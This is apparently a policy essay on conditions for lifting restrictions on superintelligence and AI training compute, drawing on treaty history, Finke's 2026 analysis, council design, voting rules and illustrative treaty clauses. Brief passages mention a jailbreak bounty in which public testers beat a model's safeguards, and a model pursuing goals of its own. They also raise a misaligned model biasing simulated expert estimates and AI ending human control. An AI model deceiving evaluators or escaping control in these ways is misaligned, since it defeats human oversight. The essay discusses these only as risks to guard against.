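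Governments had not set out policy responses to these warnings by July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid mirror bacteria as a weapon but not as a peaceful experiment. RAND wants the United States to work with China on preventing the first mirror organism, because secrecy would create suspicion and a response after the organism exists might be useless, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Monitoring would need new tools. The Greek news site Newsbeast reported in October that existing methods cannot reliably detect mirror life and that British researchers have only proposed a first test, which uses fluorescent dyes.

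### What professional norms achieve

Norms can work quickly. The 1974 letter stopped experiments around the world without any negotiation between governments, and the mirror-life warning led scientists to give up a goal years before they could have reached it. Both cases were favourable, however, because the 1974 pause was short and affected few laboratories, and mirror bacteria had little practical value and did not yet exist.

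Biologists have been less willing to restrain work they already do. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that mirror organisms fail their test for acceptable research, and reported a consensus that the risks far outweigh the benefits. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies that the two have long supported experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though those fail the same test. He also notes that insiders organised the mirror-life meetings. If he is right, a scientific consensus may partly reflect what the scientists stand to lose.

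Heritable editing is the best test of whether a norm can last. Since 2015, one scientist is known to have broken the norm against it, and three children were born as a result. That is a fairly good record for a technique that many fertility clinics could use, but much of it is due to national laws. The norm did not stop He Jiankui or make his confidants speak up, and his punishment came from a court. One violation was also tolerable because the harm fell on a few families, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium might cause widespread harm before anyone could respond.

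Leading AI companies resemble the embryo-editing startups more than the laboratories of 1974. They have private money, can keep their methods secret and expect large profits, so colleagues' disapproval would probably not restrain them for long. Their employees could still report forbidden work if there were a body with the power to stop it, although He Jiankui's confidants did not report his.

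## What the cases share, and how conditions for lifting an AI restriction could be written

In the table below, the fourth column lists who must agree before a restriction ends or loosens, and the fifth gives the default rule if they cannot agree.

| Case | Restriction | Who judges the science | Whose support lifting needs | Default rule | Verification | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
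| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientists, unspecified | The public, undefined | Continues | None proposed | No law or treaty |
| Draft US–China agreement, 2025 | Large training runs, related research | Experts, unspecified | The US and China | Continues | Chip tracking, inspections | No government has adopted it |
| US and UK bills, 2026 | Superintelligence, large training runs or data centres | Government advisers | The legislature, except for one pause | Continues | National inspectors | None has passed |
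| Developers' proposals, 2026 | Pace of frontier development | Outside evaluators | Companies and governments | Development continues | Evaluators inside companies | No binding slowdown |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | Governments, with scientific advice | Every party voting | Continues | Worldwide sensors | Not in force, but widely observed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | No lifting test | No procedure | Permanent | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
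| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties | Missiles, warheads, defences | No lifting test | Either side could leave | Some lapsed on a fixed date | Satellites, inspections | No cap on long-range weapons since February 2026 |
| Biological convention, 1972 | Germs as weapons | No lifting test | No procedure | Permanent | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical convention, 1993 | Poisons as weapons | No lifting test | No procedure | Permanent | OPCW inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden |
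| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Commercial whaling | The Commission's scientists | Three-quarters of governments voting | Continues | Inspection scheme never agreed | Still in force |
| Arctic fishing agreement, 2018 | Commercial fishing | Governments, with scientific advice | All ten parties | From 2037, lapses if one party objects | Each country polices its own ships | No commercial fishing |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Expert panels | Two-thirds of parties, including a majority of each of two groups | Continues | National reports, air measurements | 99.5% phased out |
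| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Biologists at Asilomar | The same biologists | Continues | None | Lifted after about seven months |
| Heritable editing norm, 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Unspecified | Society as a whole | Continues | None | One known violator |
| Mirror-life warning, 2024 | Mirror bacteria | Unspecified | Unspecified | Continues | None yet | Nobody is known to have made any |

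### Patterns and exceptions

The 1974 pause on gene splicing, which biologists imposed on themselves, is the only restriction in the table that ended because scientists agreed the work could go ahead safely. Under the treaties, governments make the decisions with advice from scientists, even in the Montreal Protocol, whose members follow that advice most closely.

Default rules have often mattered more than evidence. The whaling ban continued after the Commission's scientists had agreed on how to set safe catch limits, because too few governments voted to end it. The last US–Russian limits on warheads expired on schedule, without any finding that the warheads had become less dangerous.

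Outsiders can detect violations without a country's permission when the violations leave traces that cross borders, as nuclear explosions and CFC emissions do. The Soviet biological weapons programme left few such traces and stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. AI training is closer to the Soviet programme, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

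Countries readily accept restrictions that require them to give up little, such as the bans on Arctic fishing and blinding lasers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, because some of its members gave up a weapon they could have built. They got civilian nuclear technology in return, and a few also had American protection. A restriction on frontier AI would require the leading countries to give up a lot, so it would probably need a similar bargain.

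Conditions that require broad support have a poor record. Whaling countries never won the votes they needed to lift the moratorium, and later expert committees weakened or dropped the requirement of broad support for heritable genome editing.

### Three jobs for science

Scientists have had to show that a danger exists, that others could detect cheating, or that an activity is safe. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that they can do the others.

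The ozone and mirror-bacteria cases depended on showing a danger. Evidence of danger is a reason to start or tighten a restriction, and if that evidence is wrong, the restriction usually costs money rather than causing deaths. Scientists have been most successful at showing danger, perhaps because they need only one convincing way a disaster could happen.

The nuclear test ban depended on being able to detect cheating. Better seismology eventually settled most of the dispute over underground tests, but governments still failed to bring the treaty into force, partly for reasons other than detection. Doubts about detection also helped to defeat the inspection protocol for biological weapons.

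Lifting the restrictions on whaling, Arctic fishing and gene editing depended on showing that the activity was safe, which the superintelligence statement also asks for. Safety is harder to show because scientists have to rule out every serious way that things could go wrong. The whaling scientists came closest. They could simulate a century of hunting because they knew roughly how whales breed and die, but nobody has a comparable model of a superintelligence.

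An AI agreement would need a separate answer to each of the three questions, often from different people. An expert on satellite images may know whether China could hide a data centre but have no useful opinion on whether a superintelligence would obey its builders.

### Which AI restrictions could carry the two conditions

A ban on superintelligence fits both conditions best. Ordinary people can decide whether they want machines that greatly outperform them, and the ban would not require withdrawing any existing product. But, as Dean Ball objects, a ban may prevent the research needed to lift it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this. It would let the technical body authorise training above the ceiling for safety evaluations unless the US or China objected.

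Limits on training compute need a different kind of test. Scientists cannot sensibly declare 10²⁵ FLOP safe forever, because better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained under the same limit, even if no condition for relaxing it has been met. Experts would have to be able to recommend lowering the limit as well as raising it. A poll on FLOP would mean very little, so broad support would have to mean agreement among governments.

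Research limits are the restrictions least suited to a condition of scientific consensus and broad support. They would stop many of the experts from doing the work that keeps them expert, and the public could hardly judge which training methods to permit. Lifting them by mistake is also hard to undo, since governments cannot withdraw an idea after researchers have published it. If an agreement contains research limits, they should probably be lifted last, with licensed exceptions for safety work while they are in force.

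A pause on new data centres hardly needs a scientific consensus about superintelligence. Much of the opposition concerns electricity bills and noise, and local votes can measure support directly. A fixed term would suit such a pause better, though chips already installed would become more useful as algorithms improved. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version of the American moratorium in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (June 2026). Like the U.S. Senate version, it would last until further legislation is passed rather than until a set date. The Senate version's requirement that a later law "expressly terminates" the moratorium is worth copying, because it prevents arguments over whether the restriction has ended.

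One agreement could specify separately when, or whether, each restriction ends. Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, would permanently ban superintelligence but only temporarily pause advanced AI.

### Finke's analysis of lifting conditions

Finke's July 2026 paper is almost entirely about how a restriction on AI would end, which most proposals cover only briefly. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, and that some countries outside the agreement could still build up a serious AI programme. The parties cannot shut down each other's chips remotely, so a party that cheats mainly risks its reputation.

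Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which is a test for raising the cap, perhaps in several steps, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Finke treats termination conditions as a subset of relaxation conditions because raising the cap far enough has the same effect as ending the agreement.

He judges each condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents try to keep it from being met.
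- Verifiability is how easily all the parties can tell that someone has met the condition.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a government keeps to leave if it changes its mind. A government with too little freedom is more likely to cheat.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The current American and Chinese governments have shown little sign of such fear, and Finke expects less worried governments to care more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

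| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
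| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and includes a scientific-consensus condition. Preparedness is the only type graded high for accuracy. As a rough check, if low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness scores 23, the incident test 21, and the others between 17 and 19.

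The incident test's second place seems too high. Finke himself calls a lack of incidents weak evidence, since weaker systems could behave well under the cap while stronger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. He cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. With a low grade for accuracy, the test's score would fall to 17 points.

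A condition that requires a global AI project has a different flaw. If a particular country must take part, that country can keep the cap in place by staying out.

### What preparedness might mean

Finke considers several ways to measure preparedness and endorses none of them as sufficient alone. One would have experts forecast the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, both with and without the agreement. (His decision rule seems to be the wrong way round, since it would end the agreement when the agreement was making the world substantially safer.)

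Another way to write the condition would be to set specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed extracting a neural network's algorithm and proving mathematically that it meets safety requirements. The condition might require such proofs for a class of systems that could deliver much of AI's economic benefit. Finke notes that many developers treat this as intractable.

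Governments could also require a capable model to withstand attacks by paid testers. Finke's example shows why the length of the test matters. In about 3,000 hours of work, no tester found a method that got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A fourth approach would require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely through the concepts it uses internally, but they have not agreed on what a complete explanation would be.

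These tests measure different dangers. A model that resists attackers might still pursue goals of its own, and one with a proof of safety might put millions of people out of work. Finke therefore proposes that governments also submit plans for AI's effects on their societies.

### Finke's recommendation

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and they need the parties' acceptance. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party may withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

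Unlike the first ozone treaty, this plan imposes limits from the start. It makes sense to postpone setting the conditions for lifting them when nobody yet knows what good evidence would look like.

The default rule is the weak part of the plan. If all the parties must agree, one that wants to race can make the cap end after five years by rejecting the conditions and refusing an extension, even if every expert thinks that lifting the cap is dangerous. Finke gives fixed time limits a low grade for accuracy partly because developers can prepare for the expiry date, and his own plan has the same problem. He suggests letting a chosen subset of parties approve the next phase, which would remove one party's power to veto it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but doubt it would be long enough.

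Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build. A longer notice period might keep members from responding before the outsider finished.

Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice because they worry more about the country that leaves. Under Finke's terms, a party could use its notice period to prepare a training run. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed, it could then complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, which would give the others less than five months from the announcement to respond. Short notice makes sense if members cannot stop outsiders from getting chips, but longer notice is safer if they can.

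### Finke's treaty history

Finke is right that none of the treaties he surveys sets a test for ending the whole treaty. But he leaves out the whaling moratorium and the Arctic fishing agreement, the closest precedents for relaxing a restriction based on scientific evidence. These two cases don't make a strong case for a better grade, since the Whaling Commission never lifted its ban and the Arctic parties have not yet had to decide whether to lift theirs.

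The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six Finke gives. He also rates the precedent for having no lifting condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

Finke's mistake about the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, affects his argument. Japan gave notice of termination in December 1934, not at the end of a 24-year period as he writes, and the treaty ended two years later, less than 15 years after its signing. Under Article XXIII, notice from one country ended the treaty for all of them.

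Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI, partly because of this treaty's "relative success". But any member could end the treaty for everyone, rather than just withdraw, and Japan used that power shortly before a world war. The treaty is better evidence that giving one party this power is dangerous.

### Designing an expert council

Under a scientific-consensus condition, somebody has to declare that a consensus exists. Finke suggests that the parties appoint a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly, and that they relax restrictions only with the council's approval.

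Members should serve in a personal capacity, so that they do not simply repeat their governments' positions. They should serve a single long term, so that nobody needs reappointment. They would also need access to the companies' best models and the right to publish their findings, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic.

A council of safety specialists alone would be too narrow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which discusses how to estimate AI's contribution to biological attacks, recommends panels that include weapons experts and people who work on defence as well as biosecurity researchers. Unlike experts on cyberattacks, who can check their judgement against decades of recorded incidents, those who study biological attacks have to reason about events that have not happened. The paper therefore puts more weight on training them to give calibrated estimates and on recording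 their disagreements properly. A council on superintelligence would have even less experience to draw on.

The question put to the council matters as much as who sits on it. "Is superintelligence safe?" mixes a scientific estimate with a political choice about how much risk to accept. Finke worries that governments would resent a council that was more or less cautious than they were. Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves, before they know the council's answer, and asking the council only whether the risk from a particular system with particular safeguards falls below that level.

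The council also needs to know which side must prove its case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides the argument that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe into four claims, starting with the claim that current techniques can reach superintelligence. All four must hold. An expert who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would have some doubt about every claim, but those estimates would still imply a 41% chance of catastrophe (0.8⁴). Failing to prove that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe therefore falls far short of showing that it is safe.

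ControlAI's draft British bill contains a good format for the council's reports. Before setting precautions for AI developers, the minister would have to identify the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, give evidence that the precautions are adequate together, and show that they go no further than necessary. If the council reported this way, outsiders could more easily find any weak step in its reasoning.

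Dissent is harder to handle. Suppose 20 of the council's 24 members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other four put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 3.4%. A government that would accept a 1% risk would go ahead if it used the median and stop if it used the average. The agreement should therefore specify in advance how to combine the estimates. The council should also publish every estimate and ask dissenters what evidence would change their minds. If researchers can safely collect that evidence, the council should have the money to commission it.

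People will try to influence the council's answer in both directions. Companies would gain from a yes, and so would a country confident of winning the race. A country that is behind might want the council to say no until it has caught up. A long restriction may also bring safety researchers funding and influence, so they can have an interest too. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who understand the systems. A reasonable compromise is to let company researchers and campaigners give evidence but not vote, and to fund the council through fixed contributions from governments.

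*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also describes a method from the non-profit SaferAI that supplements human experts with ones simulated by language models. This may help estimate some risks, but it would be a strange way to decide whether to trust more powerful AI, because a misaligned model could bias the result.

### When seven of ten parties want to lift

Suppose ten countries have joined an agreement and, after the council has reported, seven of them want to lift the restriction. Three-quarters of ten is 7.5, so a three-quarters rule requires eight votes.

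| Rule | Parties needed to end the restriction | If seven want to end it | If one wants to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unless all vote to lift | 10 | Continues | Continues |
| Continues unless three-quarters vote to lift | 8 | Continues | Continues |
| Continues unless two-thirds vote to lift | 7 | Ends | Continues |
| Lapses unless three-quarters renew | 3 | Ends | Continues |
| Lapses unless all renew | 1 | Ends | Ends |

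With the same evidence and opinions, the restriction survives under a three-quarters rule but ends when it next comes up for renewal if renewal must be unanimous, because any one of the seven could then block renewal alone.

Which result is better depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose lifting the restriction now carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and another year of research would reduce it to 4%. Waiting means losing a year of the benefits of superintelligence, which is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as that loss. Human extinction would almost certainly be that bad, but a terrible, temporary crisis equivalent to losing 20 years of benefits would not. If research has stalled, waiting would delay the benefits and leave the risk at 5%.

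Secret projects reduce the benefit of waiting. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a secret project builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk from waiting a year is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.04, or 4.92%, hardly lower than the risk from lifting the restriction now. A long restriction is therefore much easier to defend when verification is good. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh a covert project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

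The two mistakes also differ in how easily governments can correct them. If the three cautious countries are wrong, the parties can vote again next year, though people may have died in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured. If the seven are wrong about superintelligence, the parties may not be able to reverse the decision. This favours a restriction on superintelligence that continues by default. If a pause on data centres expires too early, the result is mostly some unwanted buildings and more chips, so a fixed term is acceptable.

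A three-quarters rule that counted every country equally would let eight small countries lift a ban over American and Chinese objections, and it would encourage the leading powers to buy votes. Requiring both powers to agree would prevent this, but either could then keep the ban in place whatever the council found. If seven countries including the United States voted to lift the ban, the United States might leave the agreement rather than wait for an eighth vote, and no voting rule can restrain a great power that would rather leave.

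### A strict clause, as an illustration

The following clause would apply both conditions of the superintelligence statement to a ban that continues by default. Its numbers are examples.

1. No Party shall develop superintelligence or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to develop it. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
2. The Parties shall appoint a Scientific Council of 24 people, who serve in a personal capacity for one six-year term. The United States and China shall each choose six members, and the other Parties shall together choose twelve. Nobody may serve who has received money in the past three years from an AI developer or from a group that campaigns for or against this prohibition.
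3. Any Party may submit a proposed system and its safeguards to the Council. The Council may authorise supervised experiments on weaker systems to test them.
4. The scientific condition holds when at least 20 members put the chance that the system would kill a billion people or permanently end human control below 1 in 10,000 over 25 years. The Council shall publish each member's estimate and reasons.
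5. The public condition holds when independent surveys that use the same question everywhere find at least 60% support among adults in three-quarters of the Parties, including the United States and China.
6. When both conditions hold, three-quarters of the Parties, including the United States and China, may vote to permit that system and no other. In every other case the prohibition continues.
7. Thirteen members of the Council may suspend a permit immediately. The suspension lasts until the Parties vote under paragraph 6 to end it.
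8. A Party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, after inspectors confirm that it has given up its large chip clusters.

The strongest objection is that this clause is in effect a permanent ban. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, which is 500 times the limit in paragraph 4. Experiments on weaker systems may never justify confidence that the risk is below that limit, and even if they did, five council members could block a finding. A country convinced it could build superintelligence safely would then have a strong reason to cheat. Someone who expects a failure to kill everyone may accept these drawbacks, but should not present the clause as a short delay.

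### A permissive clause, as an illustration

This clause would limit training compute for a fixed term. The term, the extension, the subjects of the tests and the notice period follow Finke's recommendation. The other provisions are examples.

1. For five years, no Party shall allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the limit has risen under paragraph 3.
2. Within two years, a standards body of experts whom the Parties appoint shall propose safety tests. The tests shall cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Two-thirds of the Parties may adopt them.
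3. When independent auditors confirm that a model trained at the current limit has passed the tests, the limit shall rise tenfold after 90 days, unless a majority of the Parties object.
4. Each government shall consult its public as its own law provides. The agreement of governments counts as broad support.
5. If a model that passed the tests causes serious harm, the head of the standards body may restore the previous limit for six months. A majority of the Parties may renew this measure.
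6. The restriction lapses after five years. The Parties may extend it once, by two years, if all of them agree.
7. A Party may withdraw on four months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

A five-year restriction that could be extended would be much easier to sign, and it would give researchers time to develop tests while companies kept working near the present frontier. But it would end on schedule even if every model had failed the tests. Developers could stockpile chips and improve their algorithms while they waited. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the original limit would be as effective after five years as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. A government that intended to race could sign, prepare for five years and then refuse the extension.
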